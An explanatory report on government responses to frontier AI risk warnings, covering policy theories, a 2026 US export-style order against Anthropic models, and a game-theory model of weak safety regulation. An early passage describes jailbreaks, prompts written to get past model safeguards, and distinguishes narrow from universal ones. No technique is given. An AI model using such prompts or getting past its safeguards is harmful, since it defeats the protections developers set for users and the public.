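# Unintended Policy Consequences of Government Responses to Frontier AI Risk Warnings

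## Warnings, requests and official responses

Since 2023, researchers, companies and campaigners have warned governments that advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm. Many have also asked for specific measures, such as compulsory testing of new models or an agreed slowdown. Governments have often acted after such warnings, but not always in a way that anyone giving the warning had requested. A call for testing may be followed by an emergency trade order, a voluntary accord or a national push to build the technology faster. In the leading case, in June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from two of its models. The company shut both off for everyone, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

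Most of these warnings concern frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at the time, but definitions vary. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines them by capability alone, with no fixed threshold for computing power, because the frontier keeps moving. California's 2025 act, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred million billion billion), including those used for any later modifications. Under a federal executive order of 2 June 2026, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using classified measurements of what they can do in cyber operations.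 A small model that is unusually good at breaking into computers could therefore be covered by the federal order but not by the Californian act.

That talent is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help engineers fix them, but it can equally help an extortionist exploit them. Developers therefore build in safeguards so that a model refuses harmful requests. A jailbreak gets the model to do what those safeguards are meant to prevent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to write prompts designed to get past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which extract some forbidden information in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a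 wide range of forbidden abilities. It adds that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic had an interest in drawing this distinction because it was disputing an order against its own products, but an official who hears that someone has jailbroken a model still needs to know which kind of jailbreak it was.

### The warning and the request

A warning is a statement to officials or the public that a technology may cause serious harm. A request is the policy that the person or body giving the warning asks for. People often conflate the two, probably because many documents contain both.

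Some documents warn about AI risk without requesting a specific policy. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is too general to serve as the basis for a bill. The assessment by Bengio and colleagues, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, deliberately makes no specific policy recommendations. A government's response to such documents can't be judged by whether it did what was requested, and a critic who says ministers "ignored" one should explain what heeding it would have involved.

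In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* of 10 June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that frontier models already create a danger of cyberattacks on banks, infrastructure and national security, and that biological risks may be close behind. He asks that a qualified third party be required to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks, but only on those four grounds, and with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

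Requests also change over time. By Amodei's account, Anthropic thought in 2023 and 2024 that the risks were too indistinct for binding rules, so it asked for transparency instead. A government's response should therefore be compared with the request that stood when the government acted. For example, Amodei's essay calling for mandatory testing came out eight days after the executive order of 2 June created a voluntary scheme, so the order should not be read as a refusal of the essay's request. In the essay, Amodei welcomes the order as an incremental move in the right direction.

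### Who gives the warnings

Academic researchers, AI companies, campaign groups and officials all warn governments about AI, but they want different things and worry about different risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study (a survey that questions a panel of experts over several rounds) in which 272 specialists each picked the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). An even spread of votes would have given each risk 12.5%, so the experts did favour some risks, but nearly three in four did not pick even the most common one. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power will not welcome a government response to cyberattack warnings that gathers control over AI into a few agencies.

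An older dispute also divides people who worry about catastrophe from those who worry about harms already under way. Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* lists the working conditions of data labourers and the use of AI for surveillance among the second group's concerns. The second group objected loudly when prominent researchers signed the public letters of 2023. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson called the Center for AI Safety's letter "openly regulatory interference".

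Companies that warn about frontier AI also sell it. On the day Amodei published his essay, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The accusation has no bearing on whether the warning is true, but it matters for judging which results the company would consider unwelcome. A large firm might welcome strict rules that burden smaller rivals most, and its published request would not show whether it did.

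Officials also give warnings, and some of them can write the policy that follows. A security official who has spent years warning about foreign theft of American models may see a ban on foreign users as exactly the right measure, while the company that loses those customers sees it as a disaster. Any claim that a result was unintended therefore has to specify who did not intend it.

### Comparing a request with a response

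A response is what a government does after a warning, whether or not the warning influenced it. The government may pass a law, issue an order, pressure a company or set up a new body. A considered decision not to act also counts. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for proof may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

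Four comparisons show how far a response departs from a request. The target is the danger or activity the policy addresses. The legal instrument is the kind of power the government uses. The scope is the range of models, companies, people and places the policy covers. The last comparison is who decides whether a model may go on sale.

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory discovers that its new model can write working attacks on hospital software. It tells the government and asks for a law requiring independent testing of every such model before release. Three weeks later, the trade ministry orders the laboratory to bar all foreign users.

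| | What the laboratory asked for | What the government did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | A dangerous ability, whoever uses it | The nationality of the user |
| Legal instrument | A new statute, with published standards and a right of appeal | An order under a trade law already in force |
| Scope | Every developer's models above a set level of capability | One laboratory's model, and all foreigners everywhere |
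| Who decides | An independent tester | The trade minister |

The two differ on all four counts, although the laboratory and the ministry are worried about the same model. As a result, a rival's equally capable model stays on sale. A foreign hospital loses a tool it was using to find its own flaws, while an extortionist who is a citizen may keep his access. If the laboratory cannot tell from a login whether a user is foreign, it may have to shut the model off for everyone.

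The ministry may still have been right. If a hostile army was about to use the model, an order that took effect the same day was more useful than a statute two years away. The comparisons measure how much the response differed from the request, not whether the difference did any good. There is also no formula for combining them. A response could match a request in target, instrument and scope, and still give the decision to someone the laboratory would never have trusted with it.

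### What counts as an unintended consequence

An unintended consequence is a result of the government's response that the person giving the warning neither requested nor accepted in advance. Such a result can still be foreseen; sociologists separated "unintended" from "unanticipated" in the 1930s and later blurred the two. For example, a laboratory may issue a warning even though its lawyers predict a ban. Foreseeing a bad outcome is different from accepting it, though the distinction is less clear when someone clearly foresees the outcome and doesn't mention it.

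Consequences that a speaker has openly accepted belong in a separate category. Amodei concedes that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation, and that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He still wants the government to be able to stop a release. If a third party tested an Anthropic model and found it dangerous, and officials then blocked it, Anthropic would face a consequence that its chief executive had accepted. If officials blocked the same model without a test, or to favour a competitor, he could fairly say that he had not agreed to this, because he attached conditions to the power.

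Sometimes a government would have responded the same way without the warning. The trade ministry in the example might have drafted its ban a year earlier, during a tariff dispute, and happened to issue it in the same month as the laboratory's warning. The foreign hospital's loss would be just as real, and nobody at the laboratory would have wanted it, but it would be a consequence of the tariff dispute rather than the warning.

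Whether a policy counts as unintended depends on what the speaker had put on record before the government acted, not on whether she dislikes the policy. A campaigner who asks for independent testing, gets it, and then finds the testers too strict is complaining about something she requested. Later accounts should carry less weight, because people have reason to disown a policy that has become unpopular or take credit for one that has not.

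### The tools a government has

Governments can act in several ways, which differ in speed, in force and in who gets a say. A statute binds everyone it covers, but Congress can take several years to pass one. Brookings describes California's 2025 act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary company commitments into something the public can monitor and enforce. Through procurement, a government can cost a company revenue without forbidding anything, either by attaching conditions to what it buys or by no longer buying. Informal pressure may need no formal order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that in June 2026 one developer, at the government's request, released its new models first to a small group of trusted partners (organisations that the government permits to use a restricted model). A voluntary agreement puts such requests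 in writing. The executive order of 2 June provides for a framework in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, and it expressly rules out reading that section as authority for compulsory licensing. The order also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and their repair, and it tells prosecutors to prioritise computer crime that involves AI.

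An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge reach foreign countries or foreign persons. Under American law, an engineer in California who hands controlled technology to a foreign colleague at the next desk may have exported it to that colleague's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, as *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains in the Harvard Law Review. The Commerce Department maintains lists of controlled items, but it can also send an is-informed letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence. This is an existing authority, so officials can use it without waiting for Congress. However, it was created for another purpose. Export law sorts people by nationality and location, so an official who uses it to deal with a jailbreak ends up with a rule about foreigners.

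### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theory, mostly from sociology and political science, suggests reasons why an official might treat a warning about a dangerous capability as a matter of national security. These mechanisms help investigators decide what to look for, but don't establish how often they operate. Formal models are stricter because they specify what each government wants and knows, then derive what each will do. Researchers can use them to prove, for instance, that two governments that would both prefer a slowdown may race anyway if neither can check on the other, but not to establish whether real governments have those preferences.

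Experiments give better evidence about causes. If researchers randomly assign people different versions of a warning and the groups then favour different policies, the wording is the most likely explanation. But survey respondents have no lawyers advising them, no rival ministry to contend with and nothing at stake, so their answers are weak evidence of how a cabinet would respond.

The best source for the four comparisons is the documentary record of statutes, orders, letters, company statements, court filings and news reports. It establishes what people asked for, what the government did, and when, but it is much weaker evidence of why the government acted. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the expert warnings of 2023 triggered rapid political action, including President Biden's executive order that October, which required developers to share safety test results with the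 federal government. The dates fit that claim, but they would also fit a government that had meant to regulate all along or was reacting to the sudden popularity of chatbots.

A close match between request and response does not prove that the request influenced the response. Political scientists who study lobbying call such a match preference attainment, and a group can attain its preferences without lobbying. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) examines this possibility using a survey of interest-group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic, some of whose organisations hardly lobbied. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because officials may have misunderstood a warning, understood it and disagreed, or never read it.

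Investigators can use process tracing to test a causal claim about a single case by asking what the record should contain if the claim were true. If a warning caused an order, officials should have received the warning before they decided, their internal papers should refer to it, and the order should relate to the danger described. Finding such traces is good evidence for the claim, but failing to find them is weaker evidence against it, because is-informed letters are confidential and much of the deliberation behind them may be classified.

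Earlier cases from nuclear physics, biology and computer security have more open archives, and their results are mostly known. But there are few of them, and people tend to remember the ones that went wrong. Showing that failure is usual would also require examining warnings that governments followed closely. These are harder to find because a policy that does roughly what somebody asked for seldom causes a scandal.

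## Theories of why a response departs from a warning

In the hypothetical hospital case, a laboratory asks for independent testing and the government responds by banning foreign users. Sociologists, political scientists and economists have described several mechanisms that could produce such a result, most of them decades before anyone worried about frontier models. Two or three could operate in the same ministry at the same time, but they are worth separating because each should leave different evidence.

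### Mistakes and narrow attention

In a 1936 article, the sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why people who act deliberately so often fail to foresee the consequences. Sociologists almost unanimously credit the article with starting their debate on the subject (Mica, 2015, *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*). Merton gave five sources of unanticipated consequences, and four of them apply easily to the trade ministry.

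Ignorance is the simplest explanation. The ministry may not know that the laboratory can't tell foreign users from domestic ones, and it may have to act before it can find out. Error includes assuming that a measure which worked before will work again. Officials who once used a nationality ban to keep missile parts from an enemy may try the same ban on software that anyone can reach through a login. An official may also want one result so urgently, such as locking out a hostile army by tonight, that he doesn't consider later ones. Merton called this the "imperious immediacy of interest". Basic values can have the same effect when an official believes that duty requires an act regardless of its consequences. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, whose followers worked and saved out of religious duty and so built up wealth that weakened their austerity.

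His remaining source, the self-defeating prediction, concerns the warning itself, because a public forecast can change the behaviour it describes. Merton suggested that Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers had encouraged the labour organising that slowed the trend. If the laboratory's warning leads every hospital to repair its software, no attack comes. The warning then looks mistaken, and officials may discount the next one.

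This is more a list of causes than a mechanism, but it does imply that if nobody in the ministry saw a worldwide shutdown coming, the papers written before the order shouldn't mention one, and hurried clarifications or exemptions should follow the order. A memo predicting the shutdown would rule out ignorance. The minister would then have gone ahead knowingly, or without caring, and a different theory would have to explain the decision.

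### Solutions waiting for a problem

Officials rarely design a remedy from scratch. In 1972 Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed a "garbage can" model of how organisations choose. Their description, quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), includes "solutions looking for issues" that they could resolve, as well as managers in search of something to decide. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon built on this model with a theory of how the American federal government adopts policies.

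Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. In the problem stream, a crisis or a striking statistic draws officials' attention to a condition. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and lobby groups keep drafting and revising proposals, whether or not anyone currently wants them. The politics stream contains elections, changes of staff and shifts in the national mood. When the three streams come together, a policy window opens. Someone who has spent years promoting a proposal, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, then presents it as the answer to the new problem. The window is short, so officials tend to choose from existing drafts. A draft written for an earlier problem keeps the target and legal instrument chosen for that problem.

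The mechanism works only when people can describe the problem in several ways. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, treat this ambiguity as the situation that Kingdon's theory is meant to explain. A model that writes attacks on hospital software is a product-safety problem to one ministry, a crime problem to another and an export problem to a third, and each has its own policies already drafted. The opening also has to last long enough for somebody to use it, and most don't, because attention may shift to a different problem before anyone has solved the first (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). Under Kingdon's theory, then, the most common departure should be that the government does nothing.

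Almost any decision is easy to describe afterwards as a meeting of Kingdon's three streams, so the theory is hard to refute in a single case. A dated draft of the policy helps to test it. If the same officials had drafted the ban during the previous year's tariff dispute, the laboratory's warning probably affected little except the ban's timing. Kingdon's mechanism is a poor explanation if the oldest draft was written a week after the warning and discusses hospital software throughout.

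Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, gives a more specific account of where emergency measures come from. Some are plans the government already wanted but opponents had blocked. He cites the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which he describes as mostly a collection of provisions the Justice Department had long sought. Others, such as the farm subsidies of 1933, come from organised interests, and a few are new. Plans that predate the crisis still need someone to authorise them, but an official who uses an existing authority can skip that step.

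Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis, *Essence of Decision* (1971), comes close to being the founding text on governments' tendency to rely on existing authority. It argues that much of what governments do is the output of departments following routines they already have. In the hospital case, the minister wants to act today, and his lawyers can only offer him statutes already in force. The trade law he picks sorts people by nationality, can reach one company at a time and gives the decision to him. The other three mismatches follow from his choice of legal instrument.

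A response may depart from a warning because officials rely on an existing law that doesn't fit the risk well. This explanation applies when the matter is urgent, the legislature is too slow to help, and an old statute is worded broadly enough to use. If it is right, the government's order should borrow its definitions from the old statute, and the legal advice should predate any analysis of alternatives. Officials who knew the law was a poor fit might also ask the legislature for a better one later. If a minister chose a trade law when a suitable testing law was available, that choice would need another explanation.

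### A danger to everyone becomes a danger to the nation

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with the standing to speak about security, such as a minister, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something the audience values and asks for measures outside the usual rules. If the audience accepts this, the issue leaves the ordinary political process of hearings and bargaining over costs. If the audience doesn't, the speaker has made only what the theorists call a securitizing move. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) summarizes the theory as holding that security is a status people give to an issue by talking about it in this way. The theorists do not claim that such dangers are imaginary.

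People who warn about catastrophic AI have often started securitization themselves by describing a threat to survival and asking for unusual measures. They generally say that all of humanity is at risk, and scholars call this version macrosecuritization. But a security ministry exists to protect one country. If officials replace humanity with the nation, the danger becomes a foreigner who has the model. Sharing test results with a rival government then looks like giving away secrets, though it would be a sensible precaution against a threat to everyone.

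*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* finds both a language of threat and a language of risk in twenty-five statements by government agencies, technical and scientific bodies, and the media. The language of threat names concrete adversaries and justifies extraordinary measures, while the language of risk leads to prevention through ordinary regulation. The sample shows that both languages are in use, but it can't establish that either one caused a policy. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum post, goes further and argues that *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, promotes national securitization and so helps to bring about the dangerous world it describes. The post draws on Nathan Sears, who argued in 2023 that governments failed to eliminate the great threats of the twentieth century because national framings repeatedly prevailed over humanity-wide ones. The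 atomic bomb is the usual example, and *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses it as a cautionary tale about how states adopt an existentially dangerous technology and then cannot give it up.

The swap could also explain why a request to ban a technology might instead lead to a rule about who may have it. *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of talk of catastrophe in debates over military AI and nuclear weapons, finds that regulators increasingly favour risk management and non-proliferation over disarmament or preventive bans.

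Securitization works better on some subjects than on others. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) considers artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual work, and argues that an abstract threat meets little resistance when people have no direct experience to compare it with. A familiar tool, such as a chatbot that helps with homework, is harder to present as an enemy. Plausible military uses and rivalry between states make the framing easier to accept. A government that moves advanced development into classified programmes also makes securitization easier, because outsiders then have nothing to check official claims against.

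The theory is a weak guide to what a government will do because the same security framing can support opposite policies. It might justify an emergency ban, or it might justify leaving companies alone so that they can beat a foreign rival. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) contends that treating AI leadership as national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". A security framing also doesn't always lead officials to sort people by nationality. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament gives the country's AI Security Institute a leading role in testing models, open or closed, wherever they come from, and promises to share the research with allies. Although it is framed as security, this policy is fairly close to what many people who warn about AI have asked for.

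Guo and Zhang's partial explanation is that each government turns a security claim into the kind of rule its institutions already produce. They mapped the network of terms that occur together within a moving span of 15 words in official texts on AI from 2023 to 2025, counting each fused phrase as one word. In the European Union's texts, the word most strongly associated with safety was "health", and the procedural core of the network was the assessment a product must pass before sale. In the American texts, the closest word was "robustness", and the core consisted of sectors such as education, employment and finance. In the Chinese texts, the closest word was "stability", and the core concerned the labelling of generated content.

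Those are differences in how officials write, and the results depend on which documents Guo and Zhang selected. Their American texts included President Biden's 2023 order, which his successor revoked in January 2025. The June 2026 order against foreign users of two Anthropic models also fits poorly with the description of an American government that manages risk sector by sector. A bureaucracy's habits may explain its routine rules better than its emergency ones.

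If securitization changed a policy, there should be evidence that officials spoke of national survival or foreign enemies before they chose the measure. Speeches made afterwards are weak evidence, since anyone defending an unpopular order is likely to call it a matter of security. There should also be evidence that the government skipped steps it normally takes, such as consultation, and that the people whose consent it needed accepted this.

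### Who writes the details

Baptists lobbied for laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Bootleggers supported the same laws because they could sell liquor while the bars were shut. In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Bruce Yandle used this alliance as a model for much regulation. Yandle was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, and he had spent part of the 1970s reviewing other agencies' draft rules. To his surprise, many of the officials knew quite a bit of economics, and some companies were afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of the rules.

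Yandle argued that everyone involved was minimising their own costs. Firms and unions wanted protection from competition and new technology, and a well-designed rule could provide it while appearing to serve only the public. Regulators wanted rules that were simple to enforce, gave them few chances to make a mistake and did not annoy legislators. Petrochemical plants, for example, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although a target for the whole plant would have controlled pollution equally well for much less money. The moral advocates gave the public justification for the rules. Yandle thought such coalitions did best when a "solution" to a widespread public concern moved money from one group to another.

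This theory does not fully explain why a response departs from a request, because the Baptists in the story got exactly the law they had asked for, though they might have minded who else benefited. For a mismatch to occur, the advocates must also win the argument that something must be done and then follow the drafting of the clauses less closely than the interested parties do. In the hospital case, a domestic rival with few foreign customers could back a ban on foreign users and appear patriotic, provided that the order named only the laboratory.

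The moral argument that persuades a government may not be the one in the original warning. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by an economist with experience of several administrations, finds that the kind of moral, or "Baptist", argument that wins can vary greatly between administrations. Under a government that cares more about foreign rivals than product safety, the successful Baptist could be a defence hawk who had no part in the original warning. Companies adapt to this. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the major AI developers thoroughly adopted the language of national security when the federal government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan.

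Evidence for the theory would be an organised group that lobbied before the rule appeared, and a final text that contains the group's wording or the exemptions it wanted. Showing that somebody profited isn't enough, since nearly every rule helps someone. The theory is also easy to use as an insult. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with large investments in AI, used it in 2023 against people who warned about the technology, and a company that both warns about frontier models and sells them can be accused of being both Baptist and bootlegger. Yandle himself called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

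### Public alarm and overreaction

Lobbyists do best when few people are watching, but widespread public attention can also lead policy astray. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how a whole society can do this at once. A vivid incident makes some people worry and say so. Others, who know little about the subject, take those worries as evidence. A third group has doubts but keeps quiet or joins in to avoid looking callous. Each person who speaks up makes the danger easier to call to mind. Activists whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs try to start the process on purpose.

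*Controlling Availability Cascades* (Kuran and Sunstein, 2012) adds that such a cascade can change policy through legislators, agencies and courts. The cascade pulls the response towards the most vivid danger. If a newspaper reports that a foreign gang used the laboratory's model to attack one hospital, the public may demand action against foreign gangs and forget the request for independent testing of every such model. Kuran and Sunstein accept that cascades sometimes do good. Their proposed remedies include insulating civil servants better from mass demands and creating a public scientific database so that people depend less on rumour.

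In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) object that Sunstein's programme overlooks what people are arguing about when they argue about risk. They argue that rules about risk also endorse one contested picture of the good society over another. The disagreement suggests a test. In a cascade, people who began with different opinions should converge as they adopt one another's fears, whereas if culture drives the response, alarm should divide people along lines that existed before the incident. Other signs of a cascade would include media coverage and public demands that grow while the evidence about the danger stays the same, and private papers in which officials doubt what they are saying in public.

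Officials can overreact without public pressure. Maor (2012), in *Policy overreaction*, starts from the finding that many people are overconfident and trust their intuitions too much. Officials may overestimate what an event means, and a success can mislead them as easily as a shock. But Maor (2021), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that scholars too readily treat overreactions as accidents, and that executives who feel vulnerable to voters sometimes overreact deliberately. They may also underreact deliberately.

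Officials' internal papers could help distinguish the two kinds of overreaction. Officials who misjudged the danger should exaggerate it in their papers, while those who overreacted for electoral gain should describe it accurately and also discuss the election. Both diagnoses require some idea of a proportionate response, but there is no agreed estimate of the danger from frontier AI to judge a response by. A laboratory may consider a ban excessive, while an intelligence officer with information the laboratory lacks may consider the same ban restrained.

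### Powers that outlast the emergency

A harsh measure that the person giving a warning accepted for a month may still be in force five years later. Higgs explains this with a ratchet in five phases: normal politics, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality. In ordinary times, he argues, most major proposals have opponents strong enough to block or weaken them. A crisis frightens the public into demanding that the government "do something", usually with no particular measure in mind. Organised groups stop blocking one another because each can now get what it most wants. The executive gains most, since decisions must be made quickly and legislators and the public defer to it.

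When the crisis ends, the government gives up only some of its new powers. Some emergency agencies survive under new names, some laws stay in force, and judges can cite decisions that courts made under pressure. People have also become used to a larger government. Higgs compares the government's size after the crisis with the size it would have reached had it kept growing at its pre-crisis rate, which is a stricter standard than its size on the day the crisis began. He considers one ideological condition essential, that the public looks to the state first in an emergency.

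Higgs's diagram of the ratchet is a sketch without data, and it plots a combination of the government's size, scope and power that he doesn't measure. His claim is also so loose that it is hard to disprove. Washington dropped most of its wartime price controls in 1946, but Higgs can count that as retrenchment as long as something else from the war remained, and something always does. The ratchet is easier to test one power at a time. An investigator can check whether a particular emergency order lapsed once the danger had passed, whether officials renewed it without new evidence, and whether they later cited it as a precedent. This takes years, and it won't explain why the order departed from the request.

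### "It will backfire" as a stock argument

*The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives a reason to distrust the belief, encouraged by all these theories, that governments will mishandle a warning. Hirschman read two centuries of attacks on the rights proclaimed in the French Revolution, on universal suffrage and on the welfare state, and found opponents using the same three arguments each time. The perversity thesis holds that a reform will worsen the problem it addresses, the futility thesis that it will change nothing, and the jeopardy thesis that it will endanger some earlier achievement. Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes backfire, but he thought people claimed this far more often than it happened, because the argument is clever and satisfying and can be used against any proposal.

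Some of the theorists are open to this objection. Yandle set out to explain why regulation costs so much and does so little, Higgs wants to rein in what he calls the government's crisis-driven overreaching, and both chose examples to suit their aims. Supporters of regulation also use the perversity thesis. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* directs a version of it at people who want to free AI companies from rules in the name of security. Hirschman noticed that reformers have stock arguments too, including the claim that disaster will follow unless we act at once, which is roughly the form of every AI warning.

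To answer him, a critic has to say which claim she is making. In the hospital case, she could call the ban futile, because the rival's model stays on sale, or perverse, because foreign hospitals lose a defence. She would have trouble showing both, because the first claim means the ban did not change the number of attacks and the second means it increased them. Most of the mechanisms above support a weaker claim, that the response will differ from the request, perhaps for the better.

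She would then need to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the ban, which is difficult because the ban was meant to prevent an attack. Her case would be stronger if she had predicted the bad result in writing, along with the observation that would prove her wrong. Evidence of a particular mechanism in the file would also strengthen it, because a bad outcome alone is consistent with every mechanism. If governments turn out to have often responded well to warnings, a few spectacular failures show only that responses can go wrong, which Hirschman never denied.

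The table lists the conditions required for each mechanism and the evidence an investigator should find if it operated. The last column shows which comparison between request and response the mechanism is most likely to affect.

| Mechanism | Conditions | Expected trace | Comparison disturbed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance, error or narrow attention | Little time or knowledge; one urgent aim | Papers written before the order omit the result; hurried corrections follow | Scope |
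| Policy window | A problem with several descriptions; a ready proposal; a brief political opening | A draft older than the warning, with the same sponsors | Target and legal instrument |
| Existing authority | Urgency; a slow legislature; an old statute with broad wording | Definitions borrowed from the old statute; a later request for a better law | Legal instrument, and through it the other three |
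| Securitization | A speaker with authority; an audience that accepts a threat to survival | Talk of national survival before the decision; officials skip their usual procedures | Target and who decides |
| Bootleggers and Baptists | A popular moral case; an organised group that gains from the details | Lobbying before the rule; the group's wording or exemptions in the text | Scope |
| Availability cascade | A vivid incident; a public with little independent knowledge; pressure to conform | Alarm grows while the evidence stays the same; officials doubt in private | Target |
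| Policy overreaction | Overconfident officials, or executives who fear the voters | Papers that exaggerate the danger, or that describe it accurately and discuss votes | Scope and legal instrument |
| Ratchet | A public that looks to the state first in an emergency; groups that gain from the new powers | Renewals without new evidence; later orders that cite the first | Scope and who decides, over time |

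## What formal models and experiments show

The theories above concern how officials choose a measure. Game theorists have studied how companies behave once it exists. Even when a government shares a laboratory's aim and passes a rule to achieve it, the resulting product can be less safe.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

For many AI products, a developer builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as reading medical scans. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, work out what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the study in July 2026.

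In the simplest version of their game, safety is a single number that starts at zero. The regulator announces its minimum levels, or floors. The developer then raises safety to β₀, and the specialist raises it further, to β₁. They share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety because customers will pay for it. Their profits are:

- Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

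Here r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. The squares mean that each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. If either company would lose money by taking part, it declines and both earn nothing.

Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. With no rule, the specialist earns the most by adding 0.25 to whatever level of safety the developer has provided, because beyond that point extra safety costs more than the specialist's half of the revenue from it. The developer faces the same trade-off and also invests 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

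Now the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone, slightly below the product's current level of 0.5. The developer can now invest nothing, because the specialist has to supply the full 0.49. This costs the specialist 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The developer collects its own 0.245 at no cost, more than it earned before, and safety falls to 0.49. Without the rule, this strategy would have failed, because a specialist starting from zero would have stopped at 0.25.

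That fall is tiny, but a lower floor can do more damage. The table applies the same formulas to several rules, always with an equal split.

| Rule | Developer's safety investment | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist only, 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist only, 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
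| Specialist only, 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist only, 1 | 0.293 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer only, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer 0.50, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In this example, a floor on the specialist reduces safety if it lies between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety drop, so it doesn't change its behavior. Above 0.5, the floor requires more safety than the market supplied, so safety rises. A floor of 1 on the specialist alone achieves as much safety as the floors on both companies, but it leaves the specialist with no profit, and any extra cost would make it quit.

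The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every fixed revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak floor on the specialist backfires. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer takes more of the revenue. A floor can still backfire if the companies negotiate the split after they learn of the rule. With the 0.49 floor, the split that maximises their joint profit gives the developer about 88% of the revenue and leaves the specialist at zero.

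In the full game, each company decides how much to spend on performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues find that regulation can backfire whenever both companies would have invested in both without a rule. It can also backfire when the regulator sets floors for both companies but places most of the burden on the specialist, though never when the regulator sets a floor for the developer alone. The headline of Yildirim's (2026) Gizmodo article on the paper, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, is too broad. In the model, a weak rule can be worse than none only if it falls mainly on the specialist and sets a floor close enough to what the market already provides.

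### When a rule helps everyone

A rule on both companies can make the product safer and raise both profits. In the proof, the developer's floor is a small amount above its unregulated investment, and the final product's floor is twice that amount above the unregulated level. In the worked example, both companies gain as long as the small amount is below 0.5, and they gain most when it is 0.25. That value gives the floors in the table's last row, where safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.188 to 0.25.

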